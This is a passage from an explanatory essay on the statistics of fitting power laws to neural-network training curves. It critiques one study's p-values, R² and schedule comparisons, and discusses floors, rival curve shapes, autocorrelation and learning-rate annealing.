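and compares the result with Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true and the errors are independent and normal with equal spread.

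A small p is thus evidence of a trend between 50 and 200 epochs. Thirteen of Kim's 18 p-values are below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one, so most of these models clearly changed with longer training. But testing B = 0 doesn't show whether the change follows a power law, because many other curves also have a slope.

Three invented budget curves illustrate the problem. None of them is a power law, and in all three p is below 0.05.

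| Pattern | Loss at 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs | R² | p | Power-law forecast at 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fixed amount | 1.00, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.613 |
| Halves every 50 epochs | 0.400, 0.200, 0.100, 0.050 | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Falls, then begins to rise | 0.500, 0.350, 0.280, 0.285 | 0.946 | 0.027 | 0.196 |

If the first pattern continued, the loss at 400 epochs would be 0.30, about half the forecast. If the second continued, it would be 0.003, a seventh of the forecast. In the third, the loss has already stopped falling, but the fitted line still predicts a further drop of about 30 per cent. In the earlier worked example, the curve with a floor had an even smaller p-value, 0.0007, and its long-range forecasts also failed.

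As in the second row, fitting a power law to an exponential decay towards zero at these four training lengths gives an R² of 0.961, whatever the rate of decay. Seven of Kim's twelve fits to a loss have a lower R². Those curves are not necessarily exponential, since noise also lowers R², but an R² of 0.95 does little to rule out exponential decay.

SciPy's tutorial *Pearson's Correlation* also warns that a small p-value is not evidence of a large effect. On SimpleCNN, ExpHyperbolicLR's p-value is among the lowest in the study, but its exponent of 0.0137 means that doubling the training length multiplies accuracy by less than 1.01. The tutorial adds that the test cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis. With a constant learning rate, the LSTM has a p-value of 0.32 and an interval for B from −1.1 to 2.1, which is compatible with a loss that roughly halves with each doubling of epochs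 and with one that quadruples.

### With four points, R² determines the p-value

The relation p = 1 − √R² makes Kim's R² and p-values a single piece of evidence, and it follows from the number of points. If there is no trend, the correlation r varies from sample to sample only by chance, and SciPy gives its probability density for n points as

f(r) ∝ (1 − r²)^(n/2 − 2)

With n = 4 the power is zero, so the density is flat: every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The two-sided p-value is the share of that range at least as far from zero as the observed r. The range has length 2, and the two ends beyond |r| have a combined length of 2(1 − |r|), which gives

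p = 1 − |r| = 1 − √R²

The t-test gives the same result. The square of t is (n − 2)R² / (1 − R²), and with two degrees of freedom the two-sided p-value is 1 − |t| / √(2 + t²). Substituting the first expression into the second gives p = 1 − √R².

Four points are a special case because, if the values of ln y are normal noise, every correlation with ln x from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Once their average is subtracted, the four values can vary in only three independent directions, so they define a direction in three-dimensional space. Normal noise makes every direction equally likely, so the direction is like a random point on a globe of radius 1. The correlation is the height of that point above the equator. Archimedes proved that slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so every height is equally likely.

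For a budget curve with four points, p is below 0.05 exactly when R² is above 0.9025, and below 0.01 exactly when R² is above 0.9801. Ranking schedules by p therefore gives the same order as ranking them by R². The p-value would add information if the fits had different numbers of points, because it takes sample size into account. For example, an R² of 0.5 gives a p of 0.29 with four points and about 0.0005 with twenty.

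The identity also gives a baseline for judging R². When four points have no underlying trend, R² averages one third and exceeds 0.90 in about one sample in twenty. A high R² is therefore weaker evidence of a trend here than in a fit to a hundred independent points.

Only one printed p-value does not match the identity. For ExpHyperbolicLR on SimpleCNN, the R² of 0.9990 implies a p of 0.0005, but the paper prints 0.0008. A p of 0.0008 would require an R² of about 0.9984, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. The ranking does not change, because ExpHyperbolicLR has the best fit on that network with either R².

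### How much the slopes can be trusted

The 95 per cent interval for B is B ± 4.303 × SE(B). For the LSTM this gives about −4.1 to −1.6 under HyperbolicLR and −2.3 to −0.4 under ExpHyperbolicLR. Doubling the training length could divide HyperbolicLR's loss by anything from 3 to 17. Both intervals include −2, so that slope is compatible with both sets of results.

However, overlapping intervals don't prove that two slopes are equal. The difference between these two is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.36 if the errors are independent. A direct test that allows for unequal scatter gives a p-value of about 0.02. That would be significant if Kim had planned this one comparison. But HyperbolicLR stands out because its slope turned out to be the steepest of six schedules, and a common correction for comparing it with the other five lowers the threshold to 0.01. HyperbolicLR may well be steeper than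 ExpHyperbolicLR on this task, but four points are too few to establish that.

On SimpleCNN, the three largest exponents are 0.0167, 0.0161 and 0.0160. The gaps between them are smaller than the standard error of any of the three, so there is little basis for ranking them.

Even a precisely measured exponent would not show which schedule trains the best model. HyperbolicLR has the largest exponent on CIFAR-10, but PolynomialLR reached a higher accuracy. The exponent depends only on the ratio between later and earlier results, so a poor result at 50 epochs makes it larger. Suppose one schedule raises accuracy from 88 to 90 per cent between 50 and 200 epochs, while another raises it from 90 to 91. The first schedule has twice the exponent, 0.016 against 0.008, but its model is worse at every length tested. If both power laws continued, it would catch up only at about 765 epochs, nearly four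 times the longest run.

A model that already performs well may have a shallow slope because it has little left to gain. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found this when training language models to solve chess puzzles by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. For each run, they fitted a straight line to the share of puzzles solved against the logarithm of computing power. The slopes were generally steeper for models that had first trained on more recorded games, but on easy puzzles the stronger models came close to solving everything, which flattened their slopes. They therefore describe the relationship as a "local empirical trend" over the range they studied. They also checked their fitted law by leaving out runs and predicting them from the rest, a test that neither R² nor a p-value provides.

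The tuning also limits what Kim's slopes show. Each schedule kept the settings that worked best at 50 epochs, so B measures how well those settings carry over to longer runs, which was the purpose of the study. B does not measure what each schedule could achieve at 200 epochs with settings chosen for that length. The schedules also lower the learning rate by different amounts, which affects the slopes.

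### Choices made after seeing the results

A p-value is valid only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Kim reports three choices that depended on the results.

Kim compared linear, logarithmic and power regressions, and kept the power regression because it "consistently yielded the highest significance across all tasks". With four points, the highest significance means the highest R². But the linear and logarithmic regressions predict y, while the power regression predicts ln y, so their R² values measure shares of variation in different quantities and do not rank the formulas fairly. On SimpleCNN, accuracy varies so little that ln y is almost a straight-line function of y, so the logarithmic and power regressions fit almost equally well. Kim did not compare exponential decay or any curve with a floor.

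This kind of selection makes small p-values more likely. If there is no trend, a single test gives p below 0.05 in 5 per cent of cases. An analyst who tries three formulas and keeps the most significant gets such a result in between 5 and 15 per cent of cases, depending on how closely the tests agree. Kim reduced this effect by using one formula for all the tasks instead of picking the best for each fit. Since the trends are mostly real, the bigger problem is justifying the choice of formula. A high R² cannot independently support the power law when the power law was chosen for its high R².

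Kim also changed the metric for CIFAR-10 from validation loss to accuracy. With loss, every schedule except ExpHyperbolicLR had a p-value above 0.05, so by the identity at least five of the six R² values were below 0.9025. With accuracy, all six p-values were below 0.05, and those results are in the main table. Kim says label smoothing may have obscured the trend in the loss.

The explanation is plausible. Kim used a smoothing factor of 0.1, which under the usual definition with ten classes gives the correct class a target probability of 0.91 instead of 1. If the validation loss used the same softened targets, even a perfect network could not get a loss below about 0.50, and progress would appear as small changes on top of a large constant. But the loss may really have improved less regularly than the accuracy, and the p-values cannot show which explanation is right. Choosing between two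 metrics as well as three formulas also raises the upper limit on the false-positive rate from 15 to 30 per cent. An analyst who expects label smoothing to cause problems can avoid this increase by naming accuracy as the metric before training starts.

Kim left DeepONet out of the regression because its training was unstable. With HyperbolicLR, its average improvement per 50 epochs was −2,304 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4,073. No single improvement can exceed 100 per cent, so if these figures summarize the three steps between the four average results, the loss must have risen about seventyfold in one of them. The average was −970 per cent with CosineAnnealingLR and −402 per cent with PolynomialLR. ExpHyperbolicLR did best, at +28.8 per cent. Kim calls it the only schedule with a positive average, but the table also has positive averages for ExponentialLR (+19.6 per cent) and the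 constant rate (+16.3 per cent).

A power law fitted to results like these would have meant little, so omitting it was reasonable. With it omitted, the remaining statistics describe how closely a power law fits when training goes smoothly, but a developer who has run only 50 epochs does not yet know whether theirs will. HyperbolicLR, which has the steepest slopes on the other three networks, had the worst average of all six schedules on this network.

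### Fits to every epoch of a single run

Fitting the validation loss at all 200 epochs of one run, instead of at four points, usually makes the p-value very small, but much of the apparent precision is false. Each epoch starts from the parameters the previous one ended with, so a model that is slightly worse than the trend at epoch 100 is likely to be slightly worse at epoch 101 too. This is called serial correlation, or autocorrelation. The standard error formula treats the 200 residuals as independent and so overstates how much information they contain.

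Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because prices and incomes also change gradually. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Each series had 50 values. They fitted a straight line of one series against the other in each pair, and the usual t-test at the 5 per cent level found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. Reducing false positives to 5 per cent would have required a threshold for t of 11.2 instead of the usual 2. With five unrelated explanatory series instead of one, the false positive rate was 96 per cent.

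Granger and Newbold also describe a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on money stock and a category of spending. Its R², corrected for the number of variables, was 0.99. When the same analyst used yearly changes instead of levels, the corrected R² fell to −0.03. The series had risen together over the period, which was enough for a nearly perfect fit, but yearly changes in money stock and the spending category did not help explain yearly changes in consumption.

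A fit over epochs is closer to a regression on time, because its explanatory variable is how long training has run. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R² of about 0.44, however long the series is. They also report that conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend that isn't there, and that a standard correction for autocorrelation only partly removes the bias.

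Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this problem. Giles (2015) notes in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* that a larger sample makes it worse when the series are unrelated and wander. Measuring the validation loss ten times per epoch would give ten times as many points, but most of them would be nearly the same as their neighbours.

Training pushes the loss down, so the trend in a training curve is usually real, unlike a trend in a random walk. Serial correlation therefore mainly makes the fit look more precise than it is. If each residual retains a fraction ρ of the one before it, the true standard error of a smooth trend in a long series is roughly √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) times the reported one. With ρ = 0.9 the factor is about 4.4, and 200 epochs carry about as much information as 11 independent measurements. A t of 8 falls to 1.8, which is not significant. Intervals for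 B and for forecasts are too narrow for the same reason.

Economists check for the problem with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares the differences between successive residuals with the residuals themselves:

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

The Durbin-Watson statistic, d, is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when they are almost equal. Granger and Newbold concluded that a regression with strongly autocorrelated residuals is misspecified, whatever its R². They had seen published equations with an R² of 0.99 and a d of only 0.093. The statistic is useful for checking power laws because a straight line fitted to a bent curve leaves long runs of residuals with the same sign, which lower d even when R² is close to 1. Correlated noise around a correct formula also lowers d, so a low value indicates a problem but can't distinguish a wrong formula from correlated noise.

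As a provisional remedy, Granger and Newbold recommended analysing changes instead of levels. This works poorly late in training. A power law with B = −0.3 predicts that the loss will fall by 0.3 per cent between epochs 100 and 101, which even 1 per cent noise would hide.

Kim's budget curves use separate runs at each training length, which avoids most of the serial correlation, though perhaps not all. Under a constant rate or ExponentialLR, the learning rate at a given epoch does not depend on the planned length. If Kim used the same five seeds at every length, a 50-epoch run under these schedules would be the same as the first quarter of a 200-epoch run with the same seed, and the four points would share some of their random variation.

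### A test in which a high p-value favours the power law

Readers may know the opposite rule for p-values from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), whose test rules out a power law when the p-value is 0.1 or less and does not rule it out when the p-value is higher. That test is for power-law distributions, which describe how often values of different sizes occur, such as how many cities have more than a million inhabitants. It does not apply directly to a power law over epochs, which is a relationship between two measured quantities.

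A low p-value is evidence for a trend in Kim's regressions, where the null hypothesis is that there is no trend, but evidence against a power law in the test for distributions, where the null hypothesis is the power law itself. Clauset and colleagues first fit a power law to the data and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. They then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit a new power law to each and measure the gap again. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real data. If it is very low, the data are further from a power law than chance would explain.

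A high p-value is weak support for a power law when the sample is small. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law and two other distributions, and with 100 values or fewer, the test could not rule out the power law for any of them. They therefore also compare the power law with specific alternatives. Of 24 real data sets that researchers had thought might follow power laws, they rated only word frequencies "good", meaning that the power law fitted well and none of the alternatives they considered was plausible.

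They also criticize fitting straight lines on log-log axes, but only some of that criticism applies to training curves. They show that fitting a line to the logarithms of a histogram can badly misestimate the exponent. In one test, the fit gave 1.39 when the true value was 2.5. That error comes from turning a sample into a histogram, which a fit over epochs doesn't involve. Their argument about R² is more general. A low R² can count against a power law, but many other curves also produce a high one, so a high R² is weak evidence that a power law is the right formula.

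An analyst with repeated runs can construct a similar test for a budget curve, with the power law as the null hypothesis. The differences between seeds at the same training length show how much results vary by chance, whatever the shape of the curve. If the average results miss the fitted line by more than this variation explains, the line is wrong. For four training lengths with five seeds each, the statistic is

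F = (5 Σē² / 2) / s_w²

where ē is the residual of the average ln y at each length and s_w² is the variance of ln y between seeds, averaged over the four lengths. If the power law is right and the noise is normal with equal spread, F should be around 1, and a value above 3.63 rejects the straight line at the 5 per cent level.

This test uses all twenty results, whereas Kim's regression used four averages. Like the test for distributions, it has the weakness that a wrong formula can pass when the data are noisy. In the earlier worked example, the line missed every point by less than 1 per cent, so the test would detect the bend only if the losses from different seeds differed by about 1 per cent or less.

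## Can the fit tell where improvement will stop?

The power law y = exp(A) x^B has no stopping point, so fitting it cannot reveal one. An analyst can add a constant for the level at which progress ends, but a few results from a narrow range of training lengths usually leave this constant very uncertain.

### A formula without a limit

When B is negative, the fitted loss falls below any positive number if x is large enough. For Kim's time-series network under HyperbolicLR, B is −2.87, so the fitted line implies that training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 would divide the loss by about 740.

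When B is positive, the formula grows without limit, so the predicted accuracy must eventually pass 100 per cent. If accuracy rises from 90 per cent at 50 epochs to 92 per cent at 200, the power law through those two results passes 100 per cent at about epoch 38,500. Nobody is likely to train for that long, but the forecast can be too high much earlier. If the true ceiling were 94 per cent, the forecast for 2,000 epochs, 95.4 per cent, would exceed it.

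Real limits have several causes. In language modelling, the floor corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) adds that a straight line on log-log axes is an approximation that holds only far above that floor. In image classification, wrong or ambiguous labels create a similar floor. A small model or data set makes a training curve level off above these floors.

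The stopping point also depends on the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that scores on a multiple-choice benchmark can stop rising while the model's loss is still falling.

### Adding a floor

The usual remedy is to add the floor as a third constant, E:

y = E + exp(A) x^B

For an accuracy, the second term has a minus sign and E is a ceiling.

Taking logarithms no longer produces a straight line, because ln(E + exp(A) x^B) does not separate into simpler terms. Only the excess loss is still straight on log-log axes:

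ln(y − E) = A + B ln x

Since E is unknown, a program has to search for it. One way is to try many values of E, fit a straight line for each and keep the value whose line best matches the data. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) searched over the exponent instead, trying values from −0.99 to −0.01 and solving for the other two constants at each.

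Either search may find many answers that fit almost equally well. The next table shows lines fitted to ln(y − E) for four assumed values of the floor E, using the four losses from the earlier worked example, where the true floor is 0.10.

| Assumed floor E | Exponent B | exp(A) | Largest miss | Forecast at 2,000 epochs | Forecast at 20,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | 1.09 | 0.8% | 0.104 | 0.051 |
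| 0.05 | −0.38 | 1.22 | 0.5% | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | −0.50 | 1.60 | 0% | 0.136 | 0.111 |
| 0.15 | −0.74 | 3.18 | 1.0% | 0.162 | 0.152 |

All four curves pass within about 1 per cent of every point. If results from different seeds vary by a few per cent, we cannot tell from the data which curve is right, even though their forecasts at 20,000 epochs differ by a factor of three.

The constants trade off because the slope of the floored curve on log-log axes is

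B(1 − E/y)

The data determine the height of the curve and its average slope fairly well. At a given height, a higher floor E makes the slope shallower and a larger exponent B makes it steeper, so many pairs of E and B give the same average slope. Adjusting A then keeps the height right. Only the bend in the curve can distinguish these combinations, and over a short range the bend is slight.

For three results at lengths x, 2x and 4x, the floor even has an exact formula:

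E = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

The denominator is a small difference between larger numbers, so small errors in the losses can greatly change the estimated floor. With the exact losses at epochs 50, 100 and 200, the formula returns the true floor of 0.10. If the middle loss is 1 per cent too high, the estimate falls to 0.04, and if that loss is 1 per cent too low, the estimate rises to 0.13.

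Published fits are sensitive to the floor too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared fits with and without a floor for six Pythia language models of different sizes. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. An extra constant always helps a fit to six points, but an improvement this large suggests that the curve bends. The paper also warns against fitting a straight line to the loss minus an estimated floor, because the estimate must be extremely accurate, especially where the curve is nearly flat.

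Some comparisons hold despite this uncertainty. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studied models trained on text and images, fitting six points per system over about a tenfold range of computing power. Lowering the floor reduced every exponent. Even at 5 per cent of the fitted floor, one system's exponent for the combined text-and-image loss was 0.144, twice its exponent for text alone. So the order of the two exponents was more reliable than their values.

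Subtracting one loss from another cancels the floor:

y₁ − y₂ = exp(A)(x₁^B − x₂^B)

*Skaling* (2026) used such differences to fit all of a scaling law's constants except the floor, then estimated the floor from what remained. This reduced the error on distant forecasts from 2.46 to 0.79 per cent on one collection of runs and from 5.17 to 3.67 per cent on another. Fitting the differences keeps a badly estimated floor from distorting the exponent, but the analyst still has to estimate the floor from the same limited data.

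A prediction interval that treats the floor as known leaves out the uncertainty in its value. Zhao and Ren show a 90 per cent band that assumes both the floor and the power law. Estimating the floor would add uncertainty, which would be linked to the uncertainty in the slope and height.

### Floors that change from sample to sample

Most studies of this problem fit curves over model size, computing power or the amount of data. Their algebra also applies to epochs, because the formula is the same whatever x measures. How well the data determine E depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest x, the number of points, the noise and how close the curve has come to its floor. Kim's budget curves have four points and a fourfold range, which is less information than most scaling-law studies have. The size of the uncertainty in those studies does not apply directly to training curves, though,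 because a training curve may level off within a run of practical length, which would make its floor easier to measure.

Hoiem and colleagues tested a case with as few points as Kim's, fitting a power law with a floor to the error of image classifiers against the amount of training data. The fit had an R² of 0.998. To check how stable the constants were, they refitted the curve 100 times, each time simulating one result at each of four training-set sizes from estimates of the mean and spread. The estimated floor varied widely, even though this formula was better than the alternatives they tried at predicting error for a training set four times larger than the largest in the fit. They concluded that comparing the three constants one by one between curves is not meaningful.

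Hoiem and colleagues therefore report the error at a chosen data size and a measure of how fast the error is changing there. Both stayed stable across the refits, as the algebra of height and slope suggests. For a budget curve, the equivalents are the final loss of the longest run and the local slope at that length, B(1 − E/y).

More runs do not necessarily solve the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared independent estimates of a scaling law, each based on 128 runs of language models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied greatly. Some of this variation probably came from luck in tuning, since the runs used randomly chosen settings and the law describes the best of them. Repeating the same settings with new seeds would avoid that source of variation.

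The fitted laws were still useful. In a separate test with thorough tuning, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters extrapolated well to 268 million, which Lourie and colleagues describe as success across an order of magnitude. They object to extrapolating much further, because comparing two models eventually becomes a comparison of their estimated floors. They consider those estimates unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

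A case study by Lourie and colleagues shows how assumptions about the floor can change a decision. They compared two positions, pre-norm and post-norm, for the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside a language model. Pre-norm did better over the range they tested. In the extrapolated curves, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one. They favoured pre-norm, partly because it did better where they had data and partly because post-norm was harder to tune.

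Fitting programs often search for each constant between limits set by the analyst. An estimate equal to one of those limits can be a clear warning, because it mostly reflects the analyst's choice. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the test losses of twelve language models, with a measure of the models' sensitivity to their inputs on the horizontal axis. R² was 0.9448, but the constant, 0.9839, had reached its limit. Sun and colleagues say that it "is not an identified irreducible loss".

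### Equally good fits with different forecasts

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much forecasts can differ when several sets of constants fit the same data almost equally well. The standard way to fit a scaling law is to search from a grid of starting guesses, which does not show whether a better fit exists or whether very different constants would fit nearly as well.

Their method divides the possible values of the constants into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any constant raises every prediction within the range of the data, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions of any curve inside it. If a measured loss is below the lowest prediction or above the highest, every curve in the box misses it by at least the gap. The program adds up these minimum misses, discards boxes that cannot contain a good enough fit and splits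 the others into smaller boxes. This puts a guaranteed limit on how far a fit is from the best possible one. A related search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all the fits within a chosen tolerance.

They first applied the method to ten artificial results covering a 10,000-fold range of compute, with 2 per cent noise. Two fits of a power law with a floor both came within 1 per cent of the lowest achievable fitting loss, the measure of mismatch that the procedure minimizes. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The predicted losses at that distance varied much less, from 0.120 to 0.239 across all fits within the 1 per cent tolerance. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

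Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to be ambiguous, so the example shows what can happen but not what usually happens. The true curve was two power laws joined together, with a steeper slope before the join and no floor. Its loss at the forecast point is about 0.045, below every near-optimal forecast. The three-constant formula can represent a change of slope only by adding a floor, so every good fit included a floor that the true curve did not have.

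They also examined four published collections of between 81 and 149 language-model runs. The standard procedure, run from 3,125 starting guesses, gave one fit to each collection. A search then found other fits that matched the data at least as well, but their predictions of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed 14-fold to 146-fold. The comparison was again at 300 times the largest compute in the data.

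Part of this spread came from poor optimization. The standard fits had fitting losses between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum, so better fits with different forecasts were possible. A more thorough search would leave fewer such alternatives, and denser grids of guesses did generally narrow the spread. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei's search for the extreme forecasts was incomplete, so the full range among fits at least as good as the standard one could only be wider than the range they found. Computing a guaranteed range for these five-constant laws would have required too much computation. The 14-fold to 146-fold differences therefore show how uncertain the standard procedure can be, but not how much ambiguity would remain after perfect optimization.

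How far the forecast extends beyond the data also matters. Kim's longest run was 200 epochs, so a forecast to 300 times that length would reach 60,000 epochs. A forecast to 400 epochs would be far less exposed to this problem, although Kim's data cover a much narrower range.

### Rival curves

So far, we have assumed that the training curve follows a power law with a floor. Other formulas can match the same results but imply different limits. The six curves in the next table all pass through 90 per cent accuracy at 50 epochs and 92 per cent at 200.

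| Formula for accuracy | At 100 epochs | At 400 | At 2,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exp(A) x^B | 91.0% | 93.0% | 95.4% | none |
| Logarithmic, a + b ln x | 91.0% | 93.0% | 95.3% | none |
| Inverse logarithmic, c − a/ln x | 91.2% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Power law with a ceiling, c − a x^−0.5 | 91.2% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Stretched exponential, c − a exp(−k x^0.5) | 91.2% | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
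| Exponential with a ceiling, c − a exp(−kx) | 91.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |

At 100 epochs, the curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.3 points on 10,000 test images at this accuracy, although testing every run on the same images would remove part of that error. By 2,000 epochs, the forecasts range from 92.2 to 95.4 per cent.

A stretched exponential raises the time in the exponent to a power. When that power is below 1, improvement slows more gradually than under ordinary exponential decay, so the curve can resemble a power law for a while.

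*Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015) fits eleven formulas to validation accuracy during training so that unpromising runs can be stopped early. Algebraically, they reduce to six distinct shapes. Exp4, Janoschek and Weibull are the same stretched exponential with different names for the constants. Hill3 and log power are the same saturating curve, which is a special case of another formula, MMF. A power law with a ceiling appears both with and without a shift in time. The other three formulas are the inverse logarithm, the logarithm of a logarithm, and the "vapor pressure" formula, exp(a + b/x + c ln x), which becomes Kim's power law when b is zero.

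These shapes differ mainly in how they end. A rising vapor pressure curve eventually behaves like a plain power law, which grows without limit. The logarithm of a logarithm also grows without limit, but extremely slowly. MMF approaches its ceiling as a power law does, so its late stage looks the same as that of a power law with a ceiling. The stretched exponential approaches its ceiling much faster, and the inverse logarithm much more slowly.

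Domhan and colleagues concluded that no single formula could describe all the curves, so they used a weighted sum of all eleven. In an earlier version with ten formulas, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) had tried Bayesian model averaging, which weights each formula by how well the data support it. This often resulted in overconfident selection of a single imperfect formula. The later version also assigned zero probability to any combined curve whose forecast was below its starting accuracy. That is reasonable for most runs, but it assumes that training never ends with lower accuracy than it started with.

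### Breaks and turning points

A curve that has flattened may later start to improve again, and a steadily improving one may slow down. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such changes, in which x can be the number of training steps, among other quantities. With one break it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the limit and b sets the height. The part of the loss above a falls as x^(−c₀) well before the break at x = d, and it falls as x^(−c₀−c₁) well after it. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law with a floor.

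A plain power law, with or without a floor, either always rises or always falls, and its rate of change either always slows or always speeds up. A broken power law can reverse direction, or improve slowly and then quickly. It has six constants with one break and three more for each further break, so Kim's four points could not determine even the one-break version. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula fits any smooth curve, so it has to be tested by extrapolation. It extrapolated best on most of the image and language tasks they compared.

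Even this formula could not predict a sharp break from the points before it. When a network was trained to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. The formula could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each result was averaged over more than 1,000 seeds.

For repeated epochs, overfitting is another way for improvement to end. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, include a term for it that becomes important when training lasts more than one epoch. In their data, changes of direction always seemed to follow a sum of a falling and a rising power law:

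y = b x^(−c) + g x^h

With c, h and g positive, the loss reaches its minimum at

x = (bc / (gh))^(1/(c + h))

For example, suppose b = 1.6, c = 0.5, g = 0.00001 and h = 1. At 200 epochs, the rising term adds only 0.002 to a loss of about 0.115, which noise could easily hide. But the loss starts to rise at about epoch 1,860. A power law with a floor would predict slow improvement forever, however well it fitted the first 200 epochs.

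### What data would distinguish the curves

A wider range of training lengths helps more than extra points within the same range. In the worked example with a floor of 0.10, a power law drawn through the losses at 50 and 200 epochs differs from the true loss at 100 epochs by 1.4 per cent. If the longer run lasts 800 epochs instead, the error at 200 epochs is about 6 per cent. When the loss curve bends gently, doubling the range on the log axis roughly quadruples the error.

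Runs at successive doublings also allow a simple check that does not require estimating the limit. Under a power law with a floor or ceiling, each doubling produces a fixed fraction of the previous doubling's improvement. Under a logarithmic curve, every doubling produces the same improvement. Under an exponential or stretched exponential, the fraction eventually shrinks with each doubling.

For the accuracy curves in the table, extending training from 200 to 400 epochs would add about 1.0 percentage point under the plain power law and 0.2 under the exponential, a difference that could be detected with a large test set and several seeds. The inverse logarithm and the power law with a ceiling would add 0.65 and 0.59 points, so telling them apart would take much less noise or much longer runs.

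Data from the flat part of the curve are the most direct evidence of a floor, but collecting them requires long training runs. A single run of 800 epochs is longer than Kim's four run lengths combined, which total 500 epochs. Even a long flat stretch would not rule out a later break or a slow rise from overfitting.

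## How does the learning-rate schedule change the curve being fitted?

Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss in a way that more epochs at a constant rate would not. When the rate falls during training, a curve over epochs reflects the benefits of both longer training and smaller steps. The power law y = exp(A) x^B has no term for the learning rate, so the fitted B combines both effects.

### Why smaller steps reduce the loss

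Each correction to the parameters comes from a single batch of examples, so it is noisy. Early in training the noise hardly matters, because the parameters are far from a minimum and most corrections point roughly the right way. Near a minimum, the noise keeps pushing the parameters past it and they never settle, but smaller steps reduce this jitter.

A model with one parameter shows the size of the effect. Suppose the loss is ½cθ², where θ is the parameter's distance from its best value and c is the curvature. Each step subtracts the learning rate η times a gradient with random noise of variance σ². The average loss then approaches

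ησ² / (2(2 − ηc))

which is about ησ²/4 when the steps are small. With c and σ² both equal to 1, this level is 0.026 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01. A run at 0.1 stays near 0.026 however long it lasts, but if the developer cuts the rate to 0.01, the loss falls to nearly 0.0025 within a few hundred steps.

Starting at the low rate would be slow, because each step removes only a fraction ηc of the remaining distance. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, describe the trade-off as one between bias, the part of the loss left over from the initial parameters, and variance, the part caused by noisy gradients. Most schedules start with a high rate to remove bias quickly and end with a low rate to suppress variance. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare training to going down a slide while swinging from side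 to side against its inner wall. Lowering the rate, which they call annealing, narrows the swings.

Halfway through a 100-epoch cosine run, the model has not yet had most of the benefit of low learning rates, so it is usually worse than the final model of a run planned for 50 epochs. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that a power law fitted to final losses is therefore biased at intermediate steps.

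Extending a cosine run's fitted curve past the last epoch overstates how much further training would help. The late drop in loss makes the fitted line steeper, but by then the learning rate is close to zero and more epochs would change almost nothing. To continue, the developer would have to raise the rate again, which at first raises the loss.

A constant rate avoids both problems because, as Tissue and colleagues point out, each step is also the end of a shorter run. Many developers of large language models now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it, typically over the last 10 to 20 per cent of steps.

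### The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann

The best-known dispute over this effect is about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Both sides fitted a power law in which the best number of parameters grows as C^a, where C is compute. Kaplan and colleagues found a = 0.88, so ten times as much compute should go into a model with 7.6 times the parameters and 1.3 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla language model in 2022, found that a is about 0.5, so parameters and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

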